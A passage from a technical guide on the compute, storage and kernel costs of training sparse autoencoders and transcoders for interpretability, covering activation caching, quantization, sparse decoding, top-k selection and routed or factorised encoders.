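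A small sample can miss rare concepts. If tokens were independent, a concept that occurs with probability p would be absent from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would therefore have an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million, whereas a run on 1.28 billion new tokens would contain about 13 examples. Replaying the sample cannot supply the missing concepts, and explained variance would barely fall because so few tokens are affected. This makes a small sample riskier for the widest dictionaries, which teams train largely to find rare concepts.

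Koriagin and colleagues also ran interpretability tests on SAEs with up to 64,000 latents, and none of the scores dropped sharply at the recommended sample size. However, a stricter tolerance, requiring explained variance within a quarter of a percentage point of the best, doubled the recommended sample for three of the four widths at 640 million training tokens.

Yeung's experiments support replay at small scale. Across random seeds, SAEs trained on 98 million new tokens matched each other on 33.4% of latents, compared with 33.3% for SAEs trained on 20 million tokens repeated about five times.

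### Compressing the cache

A team can also shrink the cache by storing fewer bits per number. CLT-Forge supports int8 quantization, which rounds every number to one of about 256 levels. The levels are multiples of a scale factor, with one factor per layer. A general-purpose compressor such as zstd can then shrink the result without further loss. Draye and colleagues report that the two steps together reduce storage by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5% from the rounding.

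Their example is a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, trained on 300 million tokens, whose cache they say shrank from about 20 terabytes to about 4. These figures do not quite add up. The model has 16 layers and a model dimension of 2,048, so at 2 bytes per number the size is

$$300 \times 10^6 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \approx 19.7 \text{ terabytes}$$

That figure covers either the inputs or the outputs of the MLP sublayers, but a transcoder needs both, which take up 39 terabytes. Even if the starting size was 20 terabytes, compressing it by a factor of 3.6 would leave 5.6 terabytes, not 4. The formula is a better basis for budgeting a similar run.

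Reconstruction error does not measure how much compression changes the resulting dictionary. Yeung tested this by saving 20 million GPT-2 activations at 32 bits, making compressed copies, and training an SAE on each copy with the same starting weights and the activations in the same order. The table gives the share of the original SAE's latents that had a close match in each new SAE. Some figures are averages over three seeds.

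| Training data | Bytes per token | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, identical copy | 3,072 | 100% |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 59% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 772 | 53% |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 772 | 47% |
| 4-bit, standardized | 388 | 38% |
| 32-bit, new random seed | 3,072 | 23% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 16% |

Almost any change to the data causes a loss similar to the one at 16 bits. When Yeung altered one number in every million by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows, only 70.5% of latents still had a match. Because training is so sensitive, the percentages mean little on their own, so Yeung compares each format with a new random seed, a source of variation that researchers already accept. By that standard, 4-bit storage is acceptable when done carefully, but crude methods are harmful.

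The crude version fails because it uses one scale for all the coordinates in an activation, and a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The largest ones determine the scale, so most of the others get rounded to a handful of levels. Standardizing fixes this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding, which takes no extra space per token. Rotating the vectors as well made no detectable difference at 4 bits. The crude version did even worse on Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, where it kept 2.8% of latents at layer 8 and 0.8% at layer 16, compared with 15.7% and 18.4% for a new seed.

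Most of these differences would not have shown up in reconstruction error. For every format that did better than a new seed, the SAEs' unexplained variance stayed between 13.55% and 13.61%, while the share of matching latents ranged from 38% to about 60%.

Yeung's standardized 4-bit format moved the activations by about 10% of their length, and 8-bit storage with one scale per token moved them by under 3%. If Draye and colleagues measured CLT-Forge's 12.5% in a similar way, their 8-bit cache distorts the data slightly more than Yeung's 4-bit format, which takes half the space before zstd. Sharing one scale across a whole layer would explain the larger error. A high compression ratio can be a symptom of coarse rounding, because numbers that fall into only a few levels are easy to compress. In Yeung's tests, zstd shrank the crude 4-bit files by a further factor of 2.65, but the standardized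 ones by only 1.28.

Compressing stored activations saves space but barely speeds up training. On an A100 reading from a local disk, the fastest 4-bit configuration trained only 1.09 times as fast as the fastest 32-bit one. Unpacking the 4-bit files on the CPU made training slower than with uncompressed data, so Yeung recommends unpacking them on the GPU.

Teams whose language model already computes in bf16, a 16-bit format, have an easier way to save disk space. They can store its activations in bf16 without loss, using half the space of a 32-bit file. Lieberum and colleagues used 32 bits throughout, whereas He and colleagues computed everything in bf16. When Yeung ran GPT-2 in bf16, the forward pass was 2.21 times as fast, but slightly more latents changed than with the better 8-bit storage. With three times as much training, the difference in latents changed was too small to separate from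 noise.

Yeung's longest runs used 328 million training tokens, counting repeats, far fewer than the billions in Gemma Scope. The results for JumpReLU SAEs were also too close to rank the acceptable formats. But training with the crude 4-bit cache still kept only about 16% of latents after ten times as much training, by which point two SAEs with different seeds shared 42%.

### Harvesting from a trillion-parameter model

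For very large models, running the forward passes and getting the activations off the GPUs become the main difficulties. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that has to be split over eight GPUs, and started from SGLang, an open-source inference server that runs language models efficiently for many users at once. Inference servers get much of their speed by rearranging the text. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long array and cuts long documents into chunks, so activations from different documents come out mixed together and those from a long document come out in pieces.

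Goodfire modified the server to save activations as follows:

1. The server processes text that already exists, so the model never has to generate any. This also let Goodfire do without CUDA graphs, prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up generation and would have complicated the capture.
2. The capture takes place just after the layer's MLP output joins the residual stream. At that point the eight GPUs have combined their partial results, so the program doesn't need to assemble each activation from eight pieces.
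3. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a block of its own memory reserved in advance. This is quick, and the forward pass can carry on without waiting for a slower transfer.
4. The program adds a small record to a queue in CPU memory. The record contains the location of the copy, its provenance (which text the activations came from) and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
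5. A separate CPU thread waits for the signal and moves the activations to pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can transfer data to it directly.
6. Another thread separates the mixed batch into its original sequences, works out each token's position in its document, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

Anyone who later wants to know what a latent responds to will need the provenance records to find the text that produced its strongest activations.

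Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes collected activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, and Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so this rate implies about 110 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU if the whole model ran. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 KB per token, so each node had to write only about 150 megabytes per second. Uncompressed 16-bit activations would have taken up 43 terabytes, since Kimi K2 has a model dimension of 7,168.

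Storage is much better value here than it was for Gemma 2 9B. Harvesting the activations took about 480 GPU-hours, or $950 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, while keeping the 33 terabytes for a month would cost $660. Goodfire used 14 GPU-hours per terabyte stored, compared with less than half a GPU-hour in the Gemma example. Most of the gap arises because the model needs about seven times as many FLOPs per token and each GPU ran at a FLOP rate lower by a factor of about 3.6. Each stored activation is also slightly smaller, at 11 KB instead of 14, so a terabyte holds about 1.3 times as many.

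## Why does the encoder dominate, and what do sparse kernels save?

The estimate of 12dn FLOPs per token for a training step assumed dense arithmetic. With 100 active latents out of a million, the decoder multiplies 9,999 of every 10,000 vectors by zero. A program that skips the zeros can cut the arithmetic almost sixfold, but not much more, because the encoder still has to score every latent. In practice, the time saved is usually smaller than the arithmetic saved.

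### The six multiplications

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction x̂, and let δ be the gradient with respect to the n scores. A dense training step then consists of these multiplications:

| Multiplication | Result | Dense FLOPs per token | FLOPs if only k latents count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward, W_enc x | a score for every latent | 2dn | 2dn |
| Decoder forward, W_dec z | the reconstruction | 2dn | 2dk |
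| Decoder weight gradient, g zᵀ | a correction for each decoder weight | 2dn | 2dk |
| Latent gradient, W_decᵀ g | the effect of each latent on the loss | 2dn | 2dk |
| Encoder weight gradient, δ xᵀ | a correction for each encoder weight | 2dn | 2dk |
| Encoder input gradient, W_encᵀ δ | a correction for the bias subtracted from x | 2dn | 2dk |

The decoder's forward pass takes less computation because z has only k nonzero entries, so only k decoder vectors contribute to the sum. Only these vectors receive a gradient. TopK passes no gradient to the latents it set to zero, so δ also has at most k nonzero entries, and the latent gradient has to be computed only at those positions. Each of the two encoder gradients then involves k encoder vectors.

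The encoder's forward pass doesn't shrink, because nobody knows which latents are the largest until all of them have scores. (Routed and factorised encoders try to get around this by scoring only some of the latents.) The total falls from 12dn to 2dn + 10dk, so the largest possible saving is

$$\frac{12dn}{2dn + 10dk} = \frac{6n}{n + 5k}$$

This comes to 5.8 for 16,384 latents with k = 100 and 5.9999 for 16 million latents with k = 32. Even narrow dictionaries are therefore close to the limit of six, so making the latents sparser gains almost nothing.

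Sparse arithmetic also raises the width at which training the dictionary takes as much compute as harvesting activations from the language model, from fN/6d to fN/d. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, that is an increase from about 200,000 latents to about 1.2 million. For the dictionary with a million latents, training would fall from 45.1 billion FLOPs per token to 7.5 billion, less than the 9.2 billion needed to harvest the activation. Reusing activations therefore saves a larger share of the total compute when training takes less.

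### OpenAI's two kernels

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. Standard libraries have excellent kernels for dense multiplication, but they multiply the zeros too. Gao and colleagues wrote two of their own for OpenAI's dictionaries:

- DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one and skips the zeros. It handles the decoder's forward pass and the weight gradients of both the decoder and the encoder.
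- MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two dense matrices but computes the result only at chosen positions. It handles the latent gradient, for which the program needs k dot products per token instead of n.

The gradient for the encoder's input needs neither kernel. It only updates a bias shared by every token, so the program needs just its sum over the batch. Apart from a minus sign, this is

$$\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^\top \delta_t = W_{\text{enc}}^\top \sum_t \delta_t$$

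The program can therefore add up δ over the batch first and multiply by the encoder matrix once, instead of once per token. A dense program can do the same, which reduces its compute to about 10dn. Sparse kernels can reduce that by at most a factor of five.

The layout of the decoder matrix in memory also affects how much data the GPU has to fetch. In the formula for x̂, each latent's decoder vector is a column of W_dec. Programs usually store a matrix row by row, which puts neighbouring numbers of a column n positions apart. A GPU fetches memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so it would fetch at least eight 4-byte numbers for each one it used. Gao and colleagues stored the matrix transposed, with each decoder vector in one continuous stretch, so that the GPU uses nearly everything it fetches.

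A sparse decode for a batch of B tokens then looks like this:

```
inputs:  idx[B][k]   which latents are active on each token
         val[B][k]   how strongly they are active
         W[n][d]     decoder, one latent per row
         b[d]        decoder bias
output:  xhat[B][d]

for each token t, in parallel:
    for each slice S of the d coordinates, in parallel:
        total = b[S]
        for i in 1..k:
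            total += val[t][i] * W[idx[t][i]][S]
        xhat[t][S] = total
```

The inner loop runs k times instead of n times. To compute the decoder's weight gradient, the program likewise loops over only the active latents, adding a multiple of g to one row of the gradient for each. Many tokens may share a latent, so parallel threads sometimes have to wait for one another before adding to the same row.

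Gao and colleagues estimate the gain at up to sixfold in theory. In practice, they found that the encoder's forward pass used much of the compute and the scores used much of the memory. They also say that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. This difference can exceed sixfold because their version moves less data and divides the work carefully among GPUs, as well as skipping arithmetic.

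### From FLOPs saved to time saved

A FLOP count ignores memory traffic, which hardly matters for a large dense multiplication but dominates most of a sparse step. The table estimates both for the dictionary of a million latents on Gemma 2 9B, with a batch of 4,096 tokens and k = 100. It assumes the same chip as before, with 400 trillion FLOPs and 3 terabytes of memory traffic per second, and 32-bit storage. (The dictionary's training state is too large for one such chip, but dividing it evenly among several would leave the proportions unchanged.)

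| Part of the step | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | 77 ms | 77 ms |
| The other five multiplications | 385 ms | 17 ms |
| Writing the scores to memory and reading them once | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Adam update | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Total | 543 ms | 175 ms |

The step becomes 3.1 times as fast, about half the speedup expected from the FLOP count. Most of the shortfall comes from the Adam optimiser. It does little arithmetic, but for each of the 7.5 billion weights it reads the weight, the gradient and two running averages, then writes back all but the gradient. This moves 28 bytes per weight, whether or not the latent was active. Larger batches spread this memory traffic over more tokens. With 131,072 tokens per batch, which Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the same estimate gives a speedup of 4.6 times.

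Sparse multiplication itself is inefficient for the hardware. A dense kernel fetches a decoder vector once and uses it for many tokens, whereas a sparse kernel may fetch it for one token, do two FLOPs per number and move on. If M is the memory bandwidth, F the arithmetic rate and b the number of bytes per weight, and if every vector has to come from main memory, sparse decoding is faster than dense decoding only when the number of active latents is below

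$$k^* = \frac{2nM}{bF}$$

For a million latents on the example chip, the limit on k is about 3,900 at 32 bits, so sparse decoding is clearly faster. For 16,384 latents, the limit is about 60 at 32 bits, or 120 at 16 bits. Sparse decoding might therefore save little or no time for a dictionary of that width with k = 100, even though it needs 164 times fewer FLOPs.

Measurements show the same dependence on width. Draye and colleagues tested their library for cross-layer transcoders with a model dimension of 2,048. Sparse and dense decoding took equal time at about 20 active latents when the dictionary was 8 times as wide as the model dimension, 50 when it was 16 times as wide, and 100 when it was 32 times as wide. The formula gives limits about five times higher at 16 bits, probably because a GPU seldom reaches its full bandwidth when it reads scattered rows.

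Sparsity is harder to exploit on newer hardware. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), peak arithmetic throughput grew much more than memory bandwidth between Nvidia's A100 and the later H100, so an operation needs more FLOPs per byte to keep the H100 busy. Both chips have circuits for sparse multiplication, but these require two of every four numbers to be zero and at best double the speed. An SAE's active latents are far rarer than that and change with every token.

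Fetching, scaling and adding the decoder vectors in one kernel, without a temporary copy, also saves time. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this reduced the computing time per step for a cross-layer transcoder from 0.334 to 0.281 seconds.

### Speeds from open implementations

The largest published speedups are for the decoder alone. *Flash-SAE* (2026) is a set of kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs. On a consumer RTX 4070 GPU, with 65,536 latents, k = 64 and batches of 1,024 tokens, its decoder ran 13.6 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version, but the whole forward pass ran only 1.78 times as fast. Dense encoding and decoding take the same number of FLOPs, so even an instantaneous decoder would only double the speed of the forward pass. The 13.6-fold decoder speedup should make it 1.86 times as fast, close to the measured figure. The project's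 page says that each training run becomes nearly twice as fast, but the benchmark covers only the forward pass. A full training step might gain more, because the backward pass has more multiplications to skip, although the optimiser would limit the gain.

*Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton*, a LessWrong post, shows how much a sparse kernel's speed advantage over dense multiplication depends on sparsity and batch size. The test used a decoder with 65,536 latents and an output dimension of 768 on an RTX 4090. With 32 tokens at a time, the kernel was 12.8 times as fast as dense multiplication for 64 active latents, 1.7 times as fast for 1,024, and slower for 4,096. With 64 active latents and 256 tokens, the kernel was 7.7 times as fast, because the dense version reuses each weight for more tokens. Training batches usually contain thousands of tokens, so the advantage there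 should be smaller still.

The post also reports speedups of 2.5 to 14.5 times on five released SAEs, using the version of the kernel that checks for errors. It describes these tests as forward passes in the open-source library SAELens with only the decoder's multiplication replaced. The figures make more sense as timings of the decoding step, because the encoder remained dense and a full pass could therefore run only about twice as fast.

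Once a project has a sparse decoder, improving it further saves little time or memory. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) compared OpenAI's *TopK* kernels with a version that computes the loss inside the decoder kernel to avoid a separate pass. With 65,536 latents and k = 128, this change shortened a training step from 10.5 to 9.9 milliseconds, or 5%, and left peak memory unchanged. The batch had only 64 tokens, so most of the step probably went into reading and updating the dictionary's 302 million weights, which a faster decoder doesn't speed up.

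*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire write-up, reports times for dense training steps in SAELens on one H100. With 4,096 tokens per step on Gemma 2 2B, a step took 0.127 seconds for 262,144 latents, 0.255 for twice as many and 0.384 for three times as many. The time is proportional to width, as the dense formula predicts. Sparse kernels would shorten the steps, but the time would still be proportional to width because the encoder's work and the optimiser's both grow with it.

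### The cost of choosing the largest scores

TopK requires few FLOPs, so the FLOP count omits it. But a GPU has to read every score to find the largest ones, and standard methods go over the data several times. *Prof-K* (Dziarmaga, Struski et al., 2026) measured how long this takes for BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the B × k largest scores in the whole batch instead of k for each token. When training SAEs on GPT-2 XL with an H100, selection with PyTorch's own function took 18.5% of the step time with 65,536 latents and 4,096 tokens, and 25.1% with 262,144 latents and 8,192 tokens, or 2.1 billion scores.

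Their own method usually goes over the scores only once:

1. It draws a small random sample of the scores and sorts it.
2. From the sample, it picks a threshold low enough that all the scores it needs should lie above it.
3. It reads every score once and copies those above the threshold into a small buffer.
4. It runs an ordinary exact selection on the buffer.

If the buffer overflows or contains too few scores, the method draws a new sample and tries again, so the final selection is always exact. It took 1.7 milliseconds to select 8,192 numbers from about a billion, compared with 26.6 milliseconds for PyTorch's function. It had little or no advantage on inputs of fewer than roughly 16 million numbers.

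Whole training steps became 1.20 to 1.30 times as fast. Removing selection would have made them 1.23 to 1.34 times as fast, so speeding up selection further could save little more time. Training the largest configuration on a billion tokens took 6.9 GPU-hours instead of 9.0.

Selection takes a larger share of the step once sparse kernels speed up the rest. Suppose selection takes a quarter of a dense step, and sparse kernels make everything else six times as fast. Selection would then take two-thirds of the new step, and the whole step would be only 2.7 times as fast. Sparse attention, in which a language model scores all earlier tokens but attends only to the highest-scoring ones, has a similar problem. *HyScale* (2026) found that with a million tokens of context, selection took 47% of a training step and 6.6 times as long as the attention itself. About half of the selection time came from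 running it twice to save memory.

### Fused encoders

A conventional encoder writes all n scores for every token to memory, and the selection kernel then reads them back. For a million latents and 4,096 tokens, the scores take 17 gigabytes at 32 bits. For 16 million latents and a batch of 131,072 tokens, they would take 4.4 terabytes even at 16 bits, so a program has to split the batch or the dictionary.

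The time for each pass over the scores, as a fraction of the time for the encoder's multiplication, is

$$\frac{bF}{2dM}$$

where b is now the number of bytes per score. The width cancels out, because both times are proportional to it. On the example chip, one pass at 32 bits adds 7% for Gemma 2 9B but 35% for GPT-2 small, whose model dimension is only 768. Avoiding these passes therefore saves more time on small language models, while the memory saved depends only on the batch and the width.

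A fused encoder scores the latents one slice at a time and keeps a running list of each token's k best, discarding the other scores before moving to the next slice. The selection is exact, since a latent among the best k overall must also be among the best k in its slice. The backward pass needs only the final list. A run that uses OpenAI's auxiliary loss would also need a second list for the highest-scoring dead latents.

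Flash-SAE uses a kernel of this kind and reports that the forward pass needs 25% less memory, but describes the gains in the encoder as modest. The encoder still performs 2dn operations per token, and a custom kernel may do them more slowly than the chip maker's library. *Sparton* (2026) had this problem with text-retrieval models, which score every word in a vocabulary at each position of a text and keep the highest score for each word. A fully fused kernel used the least memory but multiplied more slowly than the standard library. As a compromise, *Sparton* uses the library to multiply one slice of the vocabulary at a time and a custom kernel to immediately reduce each slice to the highest score for each word.

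The same compromise would work for a TopK encoder. With slices of 65,536 latents and 4,096 tokens, the temporary scores would take up about 1 gigabyte at 32 bits, regardless of the dictionary's width. The wide runs by chanind-goodfire also process the latents in blocks of 65,536, but they recompute intermediate results to save memory, which makes each step slower.

A dense implementation can waste memory on the scores unnoticed. In the same project, small quantities such as biases stayed at 32 bits for numerical safety. When the program combined them with the much larger matrix of latent activations, it converted the whole matrix to 32 bits. Rounding the small quantities to 16 bits before combining them reduced peak memory at 262,144 latents from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB and doubled the width that fit on one GPU.

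### When the number of active latents varies

JumpReLU needs no top-k selection, which makes a fused encoder simpler in principle. But a sparse decoder still needs a list of the active latents for each token, and with JumpReLU the length of that list is unknown until the encoder has finished.

The LessWrong post measured how much building the list reduces the decoder kernel's speedup. Counting the active latents first allows the program to reserve exactly enough memory, but the CPU then has to wait for the total from the GPU. This reduced the speedup from 12.8-fold to 1.9-fold. Reserving a fixed number of slots for each token avoids the wait and gave a 7.0-fold speedup. However, if a token has more active latents than slots, the kernel drops the extra ones without an error and the reconstruction is wrong. Checking for this makes the CPU wait again and reduced the speedup to 2.5-fold. Reserving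 512 slots per token for a batch of 1,024 tokens used only 2.7 megabytes more than exact allocation.

During training, a sparse backward pass for JumpReLU has to keep some latents whose scores were just below their thresholds, as well as the active ones, because JumpReLU learns each threshold from scores close to it. The post's kernels don't need to do this because they only run inference.

Early in training, far more latents are active, so sparse decoding may be slower than dense. Draye and colleagues' library monitors L0 and switches from dense to sparse decoding when L0 falls below the break-even point. In their run on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents per layer, L0 had fallen below 100 by a third of the way through training. If a run uses dense decoding for the first third of its steps and then becomes six times as fast, the whole run is only 2.25 times as fast.

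The final L0 is also difficult to predict, so it is hard to choose a fixed number of slots. With the same data and sparsity penalty, chanind-goodfire's JumpReLU SAEs ended with an average of 17 active latents when the optimiser used full precision, and 70 when it stored its running averages in 8 bits. The target had been 100.

TopK runs can start with more active latents too. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, an open training library, offers an experimental schedule that gradually lowers k. Zhuo and colleagues reduced the total number of active latents across all layers from 3,600 to 360 over about the first quarter of training. Their schedule still set the exact number for each step in advance, so the program could reserve the right amount of memory without waiting for a count.

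## Can the encoder avoid scoring every latent?

With sparse kernels, scoring all n latents for every token takes up most of the remaining arithmetic in a training step. An encoder can avoid part of this work by dividing the latents into groups and scoring only one group, or by computing many scores from fewer projections. Both methods save a lot of FLOPs, but there is little evidence so far that they save much time.

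### One group per token

Grouping comes from mixture-of-experts language models. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to dictionaries, as far as they knew for the first time. Their Switch SAE consists of E small TopK SAEs (the experts), each with n/E latents, and a router, which is a matrix with one row per expert. The router turns an activation x into a probability for each expert and picks the most probable one:

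$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_r(x-b_r)\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

Only that expert encodes and decodes the activation, and the router's probability scales the result:

$$S_i(x) = W_i^{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_i^{\text{enc}}x), \qquad \hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,S_{i^*}(x-b) + b$$

The scaling lets the router learn. Picking the largest probability has no useful gradient, but multiplying by it does.

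A router can fall into sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others untrained. Mudide and colleagues therefore added a load-balancing term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

Here f_i is the fraction of the batch's tokens that went to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gave it, and α is 3. With 64 experts, E times the sum is 1 if the router spreads tokens evenly over all the experts, 2 if it confidently spreads them over only half, and 64 if it sends everything to one. Only the probabilities have a gradient, because the fractions f_i are counts. Since f_i multiplies P_i, training pushes down the probabilities of the busiest experts most strongly.

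The encoder's forward pass now takes

$$\frac{2dn}{E} + 2dE$$

With a million latents on Gemma 2 9B split among 64 experts, encoding each token takes 117 million FLOPs in the chosen expert and half a million in the router, compared with 7.5 billion for a dense encoder. The total for expert and router is smallest with √n experts, where n is the number of latents. That is 1,024 experts here, but each would then have only 1,024 latents.

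Routing cuts the encoder's compute 64-fold, but the total per token falls only from 16.7 billion FLOPs with sparse kernels to 9.3 billion, because harvesting an activation from the middle of the model still takes 9.2 billion. Routing helps more if the team reuses stored activations or trains a wider dictionary. With 16 million latents, the total would fall from 129 billion to 11 billion.

The optimiser also limits the gain. In the 4,096-token step estimated earlier, Adam takes 70 of the 175 milliseconds to update all the weights, and routing doesn't change that. Each expert also receives only about 64 tokens, too few to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy while the chip fetches that expert's weights. With routing, the step would take about 92 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.9 times. The same estimate gives a speedup of about 6.5 times with 131,072 tokens per batch.

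### What the Switch SAE gains and loses

In the forum version of *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide compared dictionaries trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small from about 820 million tokens. Switch SAEs with 16 to 128 experts always reconstructed activations less well than a dense TopK SAE of the same total width. With about a sixteenth of the FLOPs, the 16-expert version still beat a gated SAE, an older design that decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

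The results were better at equal FLOPs per token. Each expert was then as wide as the whole dense dictionary, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had eight times as many latents. These dictionaries beat the dense ones and reached the TopK SAE's final error in less than a fifth of the training steps, which also reduces the number of activations to harvest.

In the later paper, Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs needed about ten times less compute than a dense dictionary to reach a given error. But at convergence they needed more latents to match a dense dictionary's error, so higher memory use offsets part of the saving in compute. The latents were about as interpretable as TopK latents by a detection score, which measures how well a language model given a description of a latent can predict which texts activate it.

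All these savings are in FLOPs, not measured time. A commenter on the forum version pointed out that the released code appeared to score every expert's latents and then mask out those the router hadn't chosen. Masking gives the same reconstructions, so the results on error still hold, but a speedup can't be measured with code that still scores every latent. Mudide replied that wide TopK SAEs had taken much longer to train than narrow ones, which suggested that the encoder did limit speed. At the time, Mudide was working on a version that spreads the experts over several GPUs.

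### The same concept in several experts

A dense dictionary can represent quotation marks with one latent. Suppose a router instead spreads tokens with quotation marks across ten experts. Only the selected expert contributes to each token's reconstruction, so training favors a separate quotation-mark latent in each of the ten, and each copy trains on about a tenth of the examples.

Mudide and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10% of latents are duplicates. At 10%, a dictionary with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B would use about 750 million weights for copies. Anyone tracking a duplicated concept would also have to find all its copies first.

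Commenters on the forum version expected this problem with very common concepts and suggested leaving one expert on for every token. With 64 experts of equal size, this would double the encoder's work, to 1/32 of a dense encoder's.

A shared expert wouldn't help with rare concepts. If a token expresses two of them and their latents belong to different experts, at most one of those latents can be active. A zero in a routed dictionary may therefore mean only that the router sent the token to another expert, whereas in a dense dictionary it means that the latent's score was too low. This is a serious drawback for anyone who uses a latent to check for something dangerous.

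### Choosing more than one expert

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has the router select several experts and then keeps the k highest scores across all of them, so one expert may supply most of a token's active latents and another only a few. The paper's Scale SAE also learns to amplify each encoder vector's difference from its expert's average, which makes the latents less alike.

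The experiments used dictionaries of 24,576 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2. The encoder scored 768 latents per token in every configuration, using two of 64 experts, four of 128 or eight of 256. The paper reports 24% lower reconstruction error than earlier routed SAEs and 99% less redundancy, measured by the share of latents whose cosine similarity with another latent exceeds 0.9. Most of the improvement came from using two experts instead of one, and further experts added little.

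The evidence against dense dictionaries is weaker. To match FLOPs, Xu and colleagues gave their dense baselines only 768 latents, which is no more than GPT-2's model dimension and too few for practical use. The match also leaves out the router, which adds 8 to 33% to the work of scoring 768 latents because it must score 64 to 256 experts. Even so, the Switch SAE in these tests did no better than the dense TopK SAE, despite having 32 times as many latents, so the advantage Mudide and colleagues found at equal FLOPs does not hold in every setting.

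### Letting broad latents choose narrow ones

The router's choices can themselves be latents in the dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional SAE for broad concepts and attaches a very small SAE to each of its latents. When a broad latent such as "marriage" is active, its small SAE activates one of 16 or 64 narrower latents, such as "divorce" or "engagement". The encoder never scores the narrower latents attached to an inactive broad latent.

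The small SAEs take little compute because each works in a subspace of only four or eight dimensions. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 broad latents and 32 of them active, the encoder uses 75 million FLOPs per token to score the broad latents. Putting 16 narrow latents under each broad one adds 262,144 latents to the dictionary, but projecting the activation into the 32 active subspaces takes only another 0.6 million FLOPs.

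Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs with four passes over a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. With 64 narrow latents per parent, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times the compute. It also activated a more similar set of latents for the same sentence in different languages. Some of the improvement may come from having more active latents, because both kinds of SAE kept 32 at the top level and the hierarchical one could add a narrow latent for each, for up to 64 in all. The hierarchical SAE also trained slightly faster in wall-clock time than the baseline at the same top-level width, mainly because the baseline's implementation of the auxiliary loss for dead latents used a lot of memory.

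### Building scores from factors

KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, has no router. It divides the encoder into h heads. Each head projects the activation onto a + b directions, giving scores u₁ to u_a and v₁ to v_b, and combines them in pairs:

$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i\,v_j} & \text{if } u_i>0 \text{ and } v_j>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

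A head therefore produces ab latents from a + b projections, and TopK then selects among the latents of all heads. The encoder's FLOPs fall by a factor of ab/(a + b), which is 2 for a = b = 4 and 4 for a = b = 8.

Each latent behaves like a logical AND of two broader detectors. In one head, a projection responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Combining it with a projection for geographical terms produced a latent for directional and regional terms, while another combination produced one for consciousness and spirituality. The drawback is that latents in the same head can't vary independently, since they share their projections.

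Kurochkin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, using 250 million tokens for each. KronSAE cut encoder FLOPs by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. At layers 6 and 20, the versions that fully matched TopK had a = 1, and these don't reduce encoder computation because they need b + 1 projections to produce b latents. In timings of full training steps, KronSAE's step time grew more slowly with the model dimension than TopK's did.

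The method can be combined with routing. On Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE with eight experts, each with a factorised encoder, matched the ordinary Switch SAE in most configurations and outperformed it in some.

### Using the language model's own router

Some language models already sort tokens into groups. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google, sends each token to eight of 128 experts at the layer that Bistras and Johnson (2026) studied in *The Router Already Knows*. They gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 latents and scored only the dictionaries whose experts had run, so they scored 4,096 of the 65,536 latents for each token.

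Bistras and Johnson's main control also had 65,536 latents, but it grouped them by the router's ranking of the experts rather than by expert, and it scored all of them. After 10 million training tokens, the dictionaries tied to experts explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1% for the control. The figure dropped to 38.7% when they reassigned the experts to different dictionaries for every text, so the experts' identities carried useful information. Part of that information comes from the architecture, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows down where its output lies.

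Training the version tied to experts took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much accelerator time as training the control, even though it scored only a sixteenth as many latents. Bistras and Johnson didn't establish why, but they suspect sorting tokens among dictionaries, the small matrix multiplications and the optimiser, which updates every weight in both versions. A kernel written for this layout might be faster.

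### Compute, memory and communication

The designs save different resources. The table compares the designs for about a million latents at Gemma 2 9B's model dimension, with 100 latents active in the dense dictionary. The hierarchical example has 65,536 broad latents, 100 of which are active. Each broad latent has 16 narrow ones in a four-dimensional subspace.

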